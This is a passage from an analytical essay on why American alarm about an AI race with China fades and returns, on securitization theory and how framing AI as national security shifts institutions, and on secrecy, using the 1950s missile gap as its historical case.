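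Trump repeated himself in September too. After his remarks in Ireland about keeping the lead over China, he said much the same in Washington on the 26th and the 29th, and reporters covered it every time. But reporters cover almost anything a president says, so the coverage doesn't show that the public was still listening.

Repetition can also make a claim so familiar that people take it for granted and stop arguing about it. This was closer to what worried Moore. People would then debate the race less, but the claim would have as much influence as before.

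### A lead that looks comfortable

Alarm about losing should ease when the United States seems to be well ahead. Duncan wrote in July 2026 that the top American companies had appeared "comfortably far ahead" in the months before K3. Their new models could make entire video games, solve difficult mathematics problems and find security holes that programmers had missed for years.

During those months, the Trump administration slowed American companies down, delaying the public release of their newest models by several weeks because officials worried that hackers would get hold of them. One would expect this from a government that felt it had time to spare, although the fear of cyberattacks might have been reason enough.

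Then K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 came out, and within days people were questioning the size of the American lead. Firmer evidence came at about the same time from British government researchers, who found that a Chinese model released in June was about as good at hacking as American models from four to seven months earlier. The year before, the lag had been six to ten months. Opinion in Washington changed in a week, though the gap had narrowed by only a few months over a year.

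Some people never shared this comfort. In April 2026, the House committee on China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", where its chairman, John Moolenaar, said the United States had to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". In May, the opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cited Stanford's estimate that the American lead was very small. People who followed test scores had less reason to relax than people impressed by the latest American products.

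A comfortable lead also weakens race alarm, but not necessarily the race argument. In September, Trump said the United States was leading by a lot and used this as a reason not to slow down. A politician can therefore make the race argument whether the country is behind, level or ahead.

The rival probably has to fall behind for a long time before alarm ends for good, as Japan did after its economy stalled in the 1990s. A few good months for American companies are not enough. Alarm also doesn't always follow estimates of how far behind the rival is. Reports in late November 2026 suggested that Chinese models were slipping further behind, but members of Congress were then pressing for a harder line on China because of the scandal at Nvidia.

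### Meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, so American officials' statements can be compared before and after each meeting. If diplomacy calms race alarm, officials should have said less often afterward that the US is in an AI race with China, or at least become more willing to accept limits on AI.

AI was a minor subject at the May summit in Beijing. The agenda included trade, tariffs, rare-earth metals, Taiwan and Iran, and the Washington Examiner writer complained that the AI race "attracted little attention" from the two leaders. He or she wanted tougher export controls and was writing the morning after the state dinner, so this isn't a full account of the talks. But a summit that barely dealt with AI could have calmed the alarm only by improving relations in general, and any calm does not seem to have lasted long. Treasury Secretary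 Scott Bessent gave his "biggest risk" warning in June, and the K3 alarm followed in July.

The Washington summit in September is a better test because it produced agreements on AI. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. It was named after Trump's preferred term for AI, which the White House said the Chinese had also agreed to use. They also planned a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War's "red telephone". But Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep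 disputes from escalating.

Trump's position on the race did not change after the summit. On September 26, the day after the White House announced the results, he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to hoaxes. He said people who wanted to slow down were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He also rejected joint work on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports.

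Xi sounded more open to limits, saying at the summit that AI should always remain under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, pointed out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. But Xi gave up nothing by saying this, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to be careful.

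Trump did accept some safety measures on September 29, but he agreed on them with American companies. He and the companies' leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes internal and external reviews of AI, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the accord also covers independent audits and protections against AI getting into systems without permission, and that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee safety. The companies had been discussing such measures publicly for more than two weeks, so the accord is poor evidence that meeting Xi had changed Trump's mind. The same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI and said the companies had to police themselves.

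Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but said in the same interview that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. That week the Commerce Department also restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

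The meetings did not make race alarm fade, at least among the officials who took part, but they showed that the two governments can reach narrow agreements while continuing to compete. A hotline is useful mainly to countries that distrust each other, and Berkowitz read the September deal as an acknowledgment that the United States and China are serious competitors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both countries, though they want to avoid a catastrophe, also value AI as a means of competing.

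Diplomacy may have had more effect on legislation than on what officials said. The Asia Group lists Trump's dealmaking with Beijing as one of three things that held back China bills in 2025, along with the narrow Republican majority in the House and other legislative priorities. The share of Americans with a very unfavorable view of China also fell, from 43 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. That drop came before all three of these meetings, so they cannot have caused it.

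### The same claim on both sides

When both sides of a dispute say their policy is the way to beat China, the claim can no longer settle the dispute. If this has happened, a politician's belief in the race would be a poor predictor of how they will vote.

By 2026, people were citing the Chinese threat on both sides of some AI policy debates. At a House hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, cited it as a reason to set security standards for frontier AI labs and to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. In July, David Sacks cited it as a reason not to let federal agencies approve frontier models before release. Security standards and approval before release are different policies, but both would involve the government more in the leading labs' work. Dmitri Alperovitch, who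 runs another think tank, told the April hearing that selling advanced chips to China was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race, while Nvidia argued that chip sales help America win.

This makes the claim less persuasive, but if anything people use it more, since a lobbyist whose opponents mention China will want to mention it too. In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, rival descriptions of the same problem compete within one arena, so the problem can stay prominent even when people disagree about what it implies.

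The effect on decisions is harder to prove. In 2025, the Senate put a bill to restrict chip exports into its version of the annual defense act, and negotiators removed it after the White House and House leaders objected. Both supporters and opponents of the bill said they wanted to beat China, so the race claim alone can't explain the result. The White House's interests, Nvidia's lobbying and the trade talks are better explanations. But the race claim might have prevented serious consideration of less popular options, such as unrestricted sale of the very best chips.

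### Absorption into government

A concern can also leave public debate because the government has started to deal with it. Officials get budgets, staff and legal powers, and the work goes on without much argument. In this case, speeches and hearings should decline while spending and rules continue.

Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972 although poverty was no longer a central public issue. Peters and Hogwood found the same pattern more widely. In five fields, including defense and international affairs, the rate at which the government created, replaced or closed organizations was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. In defense they counted 13 changes from 1933 to 1939, 250 in the 1940s, 81 in the 1950s and 29 in the 1960s, so activity dropped sharply after the peak but didn't return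 to its old level.

Nisbet and Huge explain why such work gets little coverage. Agencies consult a few experts and companies, make changes gradually and argue in technical terms, which gives political reporters little to write about. A dramatic event can push an issue back to Congress and the White House, where more groups take part and conflict is more open. Congress then usually finds the details too technical and hands them back to the agencies.

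American policy on China has moved some way in this direction. Congress used the defense act for 2026 to limit American investment in certain Chinese technologies, after four years of debate. The act also stops federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment and services from certain Chinese companies. Commerce officials decide which Nvidia chips Chinese customers may buy. In July 2026, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that several parts of the government were studying how China spreads its AI. Most of this work will continue whether or not the race is in the news, some of it out of public view.

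But the public argument was still going at the end of 2026. Institutions can also create publicity, as the House committee on China does. In 2025 it published 12 letters from its investigations and sent 31 letters urging companies to take particular actions. Technology firms were its most frequent target. The Asia Group thinks the committee has put more effort into publicizing risks because the White House prefers dealing with Beijing. So absorption has kept the concern going, but there is little evidence that it has removed the concern from public debate.

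### How the alarm comes back

The best explanation for the calm before July 2026 is that the United States had a comfortable lead, because alarm returned as soon as that lead came into doubt. Disagreement over what the race requires probably explains some of why the race argument lost force in particular decisions. The evidence that other issues displaced the race is moderate for voters and weak for Washington, and there is little direct evidence that repetition wore the alarm down. Absorption explains why concern survives quiet periods better than it explains why those periods occur. The evidence from all three meetings counts against diplomacy as an explanation.

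None of these would prevent alarm from returning quickly. People had felt comfortable about the American lead because of the models that companies had released, and a Chinese company can change that comparison at any time by releasing a new one. Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to save computing resources for its existing customers. This was a reassuring reminder that American companies still had far more chips, but it was a much less exciting story than a Chinese model at the top of a leaderboard.

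People may also keep worrying about something after they stop paying attention to it. Kalashi and colleagues cite research from the COVID-19 pandemic that found much stronger evidence for a limit on attention than for a limit on worry. If the same is true of the AI race, a new Chinese model can revive alarm just by drawing Americans' attention back to a threat they already worry about.

The people who spread the alarm don't have to start again either. After R1, committees, think tanks and companies already had their proposals and comparisons with Sputnik. Downs expected a once-prominent problem to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered, and to recapture interest from time to time. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species*, a study of news coverage of Rice's whale, notes that some issues go through alarm and then recognition of the costs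 several times before interest declines. Race alarm had gone through at least two such rounds by the end of 2026, and reports of Chinese models falling behind in November did not rule out a third.

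## What changes when AI becomes a national-security issue

A government can go on treating AI as a matter of national security after alarm about a race has faded. National security is something like an official status, which affects which agencies handle a subject, what powers they may use and whose objections they have to hear. An issue gets this status through *securitization*, in which an audience accepts the issue as a threat to survival and therefore accepts exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

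### From a warning to exceptional measures

The theory began with the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some sentences do things instead of describing them. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is entering into a marriage. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that the word "security" works the same way when state leaders use it. By calling something a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means they need to stop it.

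Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, describe the sequence that the 1998 book built on this idea:

1. A speaker with some authority, such as a president, an agency or a lobby, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value. It could be a state, its citizens or a whole civilization.
2. An audience decides whether to accept that the threat is real and that it calls for extraordinary measures.
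3. If the audience accepts this, leaders can do things that ordinary politics would not have allowed.

The speech is only an attempt, and it can fail. Success depends partly on the speaker's standing and on the circumstances.

Threats to survival get priority because, as Wæver put it, a state that no longer exists can't deal with any other question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this kind of argument when he warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. Marc Andreessen did too in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, in which he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

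When a real danger is labeled a national security issue, who runs the response may also change, as happened with Ebola. In a September 2014 speech, President Obama called the epidemic a potential threat to global security and said he had made it a national security priority. He then announced a military command center in Liberia under an American general.

### Security as office work

Much of the American government's response to Chinese AI has been routine work, such as writing chip rules, processing license applications and adding clauses to the annual defense act. A group of researchers sometimes called the Paris School, including Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, explains security in a way that fits this work better than an explanation based on emergencies.

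*'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) summarizes Bigo's work on what he called insecurity professionals, such as police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. These people share databases, meetings and ways of thinking, and over time they bring more subjects into their work. In Europe they came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one problem, which made it harder to see asylum, for example, as a question of global injustice. Nobody had to declare an emergency for this to happen, and governments set up measures such as waiting zones inside airports through ordinary laws. Tools can even come before the politics, because a shared database encourages officials to look for threats that it can record.

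On this view, AI could become more of a security issue in a month with few speeches about it than in a month with many. Commerce officials gain experience of treating computing power as a strategic good with each chip license they handle, and companies hire staff to deal with those officials. That would help explain why policy on China keeps growing when there is little alarm about a race.

The drawback is that almost any government paperwork could count as securitization. Baele and Thomson report complaints that researchers have stretched a precise theory into a catch-all. A useful test for AI is whether security officials now make decisions that other people used to make, or that nobody made before.

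### Taking an issue out of emergency mode

*Desecuritization* is the reverse process, in which an issue returns to ordinary political bargaining. Wæver thought this was usually the better aim and summed it up as "less security, more politics!"

His main example was détente, the easing of tension between the Western and Soviet blocs. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated almost any contact with the West as a threat to their survival, which gave them a pretext for repression. West Germany's Willy Brandt therefore tried to reassure them, so that they would have fewer excuses to treat trade, travel and human rights as security matters and more people could argue openly about them. Wæver thinks this softened the regimes and made the changes of 1989 possible, though he doesn't think détente caused the collapse. By then the regimes' own elites had lost confidence, and nobody wanted to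 give the order to restore control.

Wæver also distinguishes feeling secure from desecuritization. A country that says it is secure still has a threat in mind and believes it has an adequate answer. After desecuritization, people no longer discuss the subject as a security issue.

By this standard, AI remained securitized in early 2026. The comfortable American lead eased the fear of losing, but officials still saw AI as a contest with China. Desecuritization would look more like officials discussing a Chinese model as an ordinary import, asking about its price, its privacy policy and who is liable when it fails.

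### Three problems with the theory

Under the theory, an audience has to accept the threat, but it is often hard to tell who the audience is. Balzacq and colleagues give the example of Tony Blair's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Parliament's formal consent was enough, even though the British public did not give Blair its moral support. Buzan and Wæver themselves later wrote that the relevant audiences are very difficult, if not impossible, to identify.

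How far AI has been securitized also depends on who counts as the audience. Securitization has been only partly successful if the audience is the American public, since few people rank AI among the country's main problems. Public opinion matters less if the audience is whoever can authorize action. Commerce officials can restrict chip exports without first persuading voters, under powers that Congress granted earlier.

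Acceptance is also hard to measure. The 1998 book says only that a claim must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate. One researcher proposed treating a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. This test would also make the theory circular, because if a new policy proves that the audience accepted the threat, acceptance can't explain the policy. Researchers have also mostly studied successful cases, which makes security talk look more powerful than it probably is.

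The last problem is that the threat may be real. Securitization theorists mostly set aside whether it is, because they study how people come to see something as a threat. But an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if no official ever mentioned it. Some scholars therefore argue that securitization is sometimes justified, and Rita Floyd has proposed moral criteria for deciding when. This objection weakens Wæver's position less than one might expect, because he accepted that a problem can be serious and still asked whether the habits of national defense were the best way to deal with it.

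### One proposal in two frames

Suppose Congress is considering a bill to stop companies from releasing a frontier model until independent testers have examined it. Supporters could present it as consumer protection or as national security. The comparison below illustrates what would tend to follow in each case.

| | Consumer protection | National security |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and courts | The White House, the Commerce and Defense Departments and intelligence agencies |
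| Who counts as an expert | Product-safety engineers, doctors, consumer groups and people the product has harmed | Specialists in weapons, hacking and China, often with security clearances |
| Who must prove their case | Usually the government, which must show that a product harms its users | Whoever seems to be exposing the country to danger |
| How fast they must act | Over months or years, with public comment and lawsuits | Before the next release, or before China catches up |
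| Which remedies come to mind | Warnings, refunds, recalls and fines | Blocked releases, limits on who may use a model, and export licenses |

The tests would change too. A consumer agency would test whether the model gives bad medical advice, helps swindlers or treats some customers unfairly. A defense agency would test whether the model can break into a power company's computers or explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The consumer agency would normally publish its results, but security officials might want to keep their results secret from attackers, and then outsiders could not check them.

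The least predictable change is who bears the burden of proof. If officials think an AI model is the danger, the company has to show that the model is safe before selling it. If they think China is the danger, supporters of a bill that requires testing have to show that it won't make the United States lose its lead. Neither side can prove much about models that don't exist yet, so whichever side bears the burden will probably lose.

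Baele and Thomson summarize Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which found that security language can put a disease high on the agenda and bring in money. But it also favors national responses over international cooperation, and it moves the work from civil society toward military and intelligence organizations that can override patients' civil liberties. A security frame might similarly get the testing bill passed, but with fewer tests for fraud and discrimination and less say for the victims of either.

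### Moving the decision to a friendlier institution

People who choose a frame are often choosing an institution as well. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied eight American policy issues, including pesticides, smoking and auto safety, over periods of 50 to 80 years. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), describes how an industry can dominate policy for decades and then lose control quickly. In 1957, agriculture officials convinced others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed almost the whole South from the air. Two decades later, people associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste.

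Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains that a few officials and interest groups can hold a *policy monopoly* for as long as people accept their picture of the issue. This is easier when the issue seems dull and technical, because others stay away. Groups that lose under this arrangement have a reason to take the issue to another committee, court or level of government that may see it differently, which is called *venue shopping*. If they succeed, the new institution attracts attention and gives their picture of the issue more weight, which brings in more people. Baumgartner and Jones add that different institutions can accept different definitions of the same issue at the same time.

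Calling AI a security issue is particularly useful for venue shopping in the United States because defense and foreign policy are mainly the job of the federal government and the president. A company that dislikes California's AI rules has a reason to describe AI as a national-security matter, since a state has a weak claim to manage competition with China. Supporters of strict control can do the same. If Congress won't pass a testing bill, they can ask the president to act under existing security powers of the kind the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

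Baumgartner and Jones focused mainly on how rising attention breaks up policy monopolies. Security framing may do this at first, when committees hold hearings and many people weigh in. Later it could have the opposite effect. Once the work requires clearances and specialist knowledge, a small group of agencies, contractors and AI companies controls it, which looks a lot like a new policy monopoly.

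### Security can mean fewer rules or more

People can cite the Chinese threat both for and against government oversight of AI labs, as Yusuf Mahmood and David Sacks did in 2026. The policies people recommend on national-security grounds depend largely on which threat they name.

People who see China as the threat treat American AI companies as part of the country's defense, so rules that slow the companies down look like disarmament. Abiri reports that OpenAI warned the Trump administration of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Others see the technology itself as the threat, which makes the companies a source of danger and rules a way to protect the country. Abiri, who takes this view, wants governments to evaluate risky models, make companies liable for harm and screen orders for synthetic DNA, because he thinks removing such safeguards would give adversaries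 better weapons. People can also combine the two views and support few rules at home with strict export controls.

The deregulatory version is an odd case for securitization theory. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde expected leaders to use a threat to claim extra powers for the state. In the race argument, the exceptional measure is often to suspend safeguards the state would otherwise apply. Private companies then benefit most, although officials still decide which safeguards to suspend.

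Security framing probably suits concern about China better than concern about AI accidents. Wæver doubted that environmental damage should be treated as a security issue, partly because nobody intends it. Traditional security thinking is about a contest of wills with an opponent. China fits that model easily, but an AI accident fits it about as badly as pollution does. This may be one reason the accidents involving AI agents in 2026 so quickly led to talk about China. The poor fit doesn't make the accidents less dangerous, but it suggests that people who use security language to draw attention to them risk shifting the discussion to China.

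### What three governments mean by safety

Governments that describe the dangers of AI in the same words may be regulating different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025, to see what each government's bureaucracy does with a general fear of AI.

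They built a *semantic network* for each government, a map of which terms tend to appear close together. A window of 15 words moved through the texts, and the researchers counted how often two terms fell inside it at the same time. They scored each pair with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*))] ÷ [−log₂ P(*x*, *y*)]

Here P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the term *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both terms. Suppose two terms each appear in 10 percent of windows. By chance they would appear together in 1 percent, which gives a score of 0. If they appear together in 5 percent, the score is about 0.54, out of a maximum of 1. Guo and Zhang also calculated which terms have the most links to other well-linked terms, and took these to show how each government puts its policy into practice.

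| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms most closely tied to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
| Terms with the most influential links | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labeling |
| Uses of "safety" in the texts | 154 | 26 | 196 |

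European texts treat AI as a product that must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets legal requirements, sometimes done by an outside certifier. American texts treat it more as an engineered system that should work reliably, and their concerns differ between schools, workplaces and banks. Chinese texts connect it with social stability and with control over what AI systems produce. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name, so a joint statement on "AI safety" may hide the lack of any real agreement.

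This is a useful warning for the talks between Washington and Beijing, but the American results are shaky. "Finance" ranks among the most influential American terms although it appears only six times, so a few sentences that list several sectors could have produced that ranking. Guo and Zhang don't report how many documents they used. Their example of an American text is President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so their network may describe the previous administration better than the current one.

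The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang treat the merging of the two ideas as a feature of Chinese government, but some of that merging may come from the language. They acknowledge that official texts describe what governments intend, not necessarily what they enforce.

Two governments can define safety differently and still want the same chips, so the study goes too far in arguing that countries regulating different objects cannot be competing over a single asset. It also did not measure talk of a race, so it provides little evidence of how often officials used the race claim. Its finding does fit the Paris School's view that once a fear reaches an agency, the agency's existing habits strongly influence what happens next.

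### Whether race talk creates the race

Liu and Widder's feedback loop, in which people cite measures taken to win the race as proof that there is one, could run entirely inside the United States. A stronger claim is that American race talk changes what China does. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about this early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one, such as an incentive for developers to cut corners, and argued that the talk could help bring the race about. They thought the talk had some basis, since research groups were already competing for scarce talent and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI.

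The argument relies on the *security dilemma*. When one state acts to protect itself, others can't tell whether it is preparing to defend or to attack, so they take precautions, and everyone ends up less secure (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025). American officials say they must dominate AI. Chinese officials can't be sure what the Americans would do with that dominance, so they spend more and become less willing to accept limits. American officials then point to the Chinese response as proof that they were right to seek dominance.

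Some evidence from China supports this. The Chinese conference participant who complained about the phrase "global dominance" was describing this process, and the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu said that other companies left him no choice but to race. American chip controls also gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, whatever its leaders thought about superintelligence. But two people's remarks are weak evidence about a whole country, and the chip controls show the effect of policy more than of talk.

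Other evidence suggests that talk alone may not be enough to start a race. China's State Council was already calling AI a focus of international competition in July 2017, when American politicians were only starting to discuss it, so China had its own reasons to compete. Since then the talk has become much more extreme. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. If talk were enough, one might expect China to have announced something similar, but there was still little sign of a Chinese drive toward superintelligence in October 2026.

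The commission's wording resembles Sam Altman's doubtful 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", although there is no evidence that his claim led to the recommendation. Still, a country could start racing just because it mistakenly believes its rival already has, and the rival might then respond to that country's real program.

American talk and policy have probably made China more determined to compete in chips and less receptive to arguments for restraint, but they have not yet produced a Chinese race to superintelligence. More people now argue that the race is self-fulfilling, but this adds less support than it might seem to, because some of the sources are connected. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of essays that makes this argument, published by a project at the University of Cambridge, where Cave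 and Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article on the AI race. Better evidence would come from Chinese decisions shown to be responses to American statements, but Chinese officials rarely explain their decisions in public.

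## How secrecy feeds alarm and hides it

American officials do not always explain their decisions either, and some of what they know about AI is secret. This gives them an advantage in arguments about an AI race, because they can cite evidence that outsiders cannot check. When Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned chips, people without access to intelligence reports or company records could only decide whether to trust him. Critics who think a threat is exaggerated have a harder case to make, because even if they show that the public evidence is weak, an official can always reply that the secret evidence is stronger.

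Secrecy also changes who takes part, because decisions move into closed briefings for people with security clearances, who may not repeat what they hear. This is one way a subject can drop out of the news while remaining a priority inside government.

Secret claims can be true. The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a good case for studying how far to trust them, because the US government has since declassified many of the estimates behind it.

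### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik in October. Many Americans came to believe the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a supposed difference that became known as the missile gap.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said publicly in February 1959 that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. The US defense secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that year that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

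The official estimates of Soviet missiles were secret, but they still influenced public debate. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed them in a 1968 paper that the CIA (1970) kept for its official history. He wrote that both defenders and critics of the administration had publicly used the gist of the estimates, and sometimes their specific conclusions. So voters heard selected results without the doubts that came with them.

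In December 1957, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 working ICBMs at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint an internal CIA history that compares the next major estimate, from February 1960, with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Main estimate | Air Force estimate |
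|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high.

Soviet secrecy was a major cause of the error. Foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and the CIA had no well-placed agents in the missile program for most of the 1950s. American U-2 spy planes photographed the main test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles. So the analysts did not take the lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles as proof that there were none.

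That was reasonable when they had seen so little. Suppose the Soviets had 20 launch sites scattered at random, and American aircraft had photographed 5 percent of the possible locations. The chance of missing all 20 would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so finding nothing would prove little. If the aircraft had photographed half the locations, the chance would be about one in a million. Real launch sites are not scattered at random, and clouds spoil photographs, but the comparison shows why coverage matters. People who heard that the planes had found no missiles could not tell how reassuring this was, because the extent of the coverage was secret too.

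The CIA also had indirect reasons for doubt. A panel of missile experts had expected 30 to 40 completed Soviet ICBM tests by July 1959, but the Soviets had completed only 25 by late August. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of about 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers. His analysts found no sign of such an effort.

### Secrets within the government

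Officials with security clearances did not all have the same evidence. For some time, the Air Force did not share the evidence behind its long list of suspected launch sites with the committee that reviewed missile intelligence. In 1960, the committee's working group examined about 95 candidate locations. It classed one, the known test range, as confirmed, none as probable and four as possible. It left twelve undetermined and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

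The Air Force nevertheless raised its projections later that year, while the other agencies lowered theirs. It stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, since it wanted money for its own bombers and missiles. But self-interest does not explain the whole error, because even the lowest estimate, the Army and Navy's figure of about 50 missiles by mid-1961, was more than ten times too high.

Closed hearings did not settle the matter either. In January 1960, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, testified in secret before two Senate panels led by Lyndon Johnson. Thomas Gates, the new defense secretary, had just said that there was no missile gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to build and not only what they could build. Johnson asked why the administration had changed its "yardstick". Dulles replied that the CIA also had new evidence, but he was guarded about some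 of it even in a closed hearing. When he said that the CIA did not know how many Soviet missiles had failed before launch, Senator Stuart Symington asked whether he did not know or did not want to say. Dulles answered that the sources on failures were highly sensitive, and that the CIA learned little about failures before launch. The senators remained skeptical. The lower estimate was closer to the truth, but it looked like a political maneuver to people who could not inspect the evidence.

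### How the alarm ended

In August 1960, the first fully successful satellite in the secret Corona program photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. But according to Stoertz, the estimate of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers was substantially unchanged at the November election. President Eisenhower had good grounds to doubt the missile gap, and he could not fully explain them without exposing American spying methods, but he did not yet have proof. People sometimes overstate what he knew by saying that he knew the gap was false but could not reveal the proof.

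Kennedy had access to some secret information too. According to Military Wiki, Dulles briefed him and Johnson on the differing estimates in July 1960. All the estimates were too high, so the briefing gave Kennedy little reason to drop the subject.

After Kennedy won, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, examined the Corona photographs with his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had strongly believed in the gap. They saw no launchers. In February 1961 McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, but Kennedy soon told reporters that it was too early to judge. That month the CIA's Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, admitted in a draft briefing for Congress that "we do not know precisely how many ICBMs" the Soviets had.

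The estimates then fell quickly. In June 1961 the agencies put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 ICBMs, according to Gresham, and in September at 10 to 25 launchers. By then satellites had covered much more of the Soviet Union. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Bird and Bird conclude that by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

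In October 1961, Gilpatric said in a speech that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets had used. He did not publish the photographs, and the government kept Corona secret until 1995. The public had to rely on officials citing evidence it could not see, first for the claim that there was a missile gap and then for the news that there was none. The alarm probably faded more easily because the politicians who had spread it were now in office, with access to the evidence and no opponent to blame.

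### The case for secrecy

The Soviets executed Penkovsky, and they could have hidden or disguised launchers if they had known what American satellites could see. Exposing a source can therefore get people killed and cut off the evidence needed to correct the next false alarm. One compromise, suggested by Gilpatric's speech, is to publish a conclusion but keep its source secret. People still have to trust the officials, though, and the officials' earlier estimates had been badly wrong.

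The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went unusually far to control knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Normally an official reads a document and decides whether to classify it. Under the Act, information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power was secret from the moment it existed, unless the government released it. This rule, known as *born secret*, could cover an idea that a private citizen worked out from library books.

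Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that companies could build power reactors, but kept the rule for information that the government had not released. In 1979, the government used the rule to get a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was constitutional. The case also showed that a scientific idea is hard to keep secret once people outside government can work it out.

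AI research can produce dangerous information too, such as a list of unpatched security holes in hospital software or a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon. The Trump administration has not applied a born-secret rule to it. Its June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure how good models are at hacking, but it does not classify the models or the research. There is a decent case for keeping such tests secret, because attackers could learn from published questions and developers could train their models to do well on them.

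### The reactor study that the government did not publish

The missile gap involved secrets about a rival, but secrecy about a country's own technology can hide the technology's dangers and so weaken the case for regulating it.

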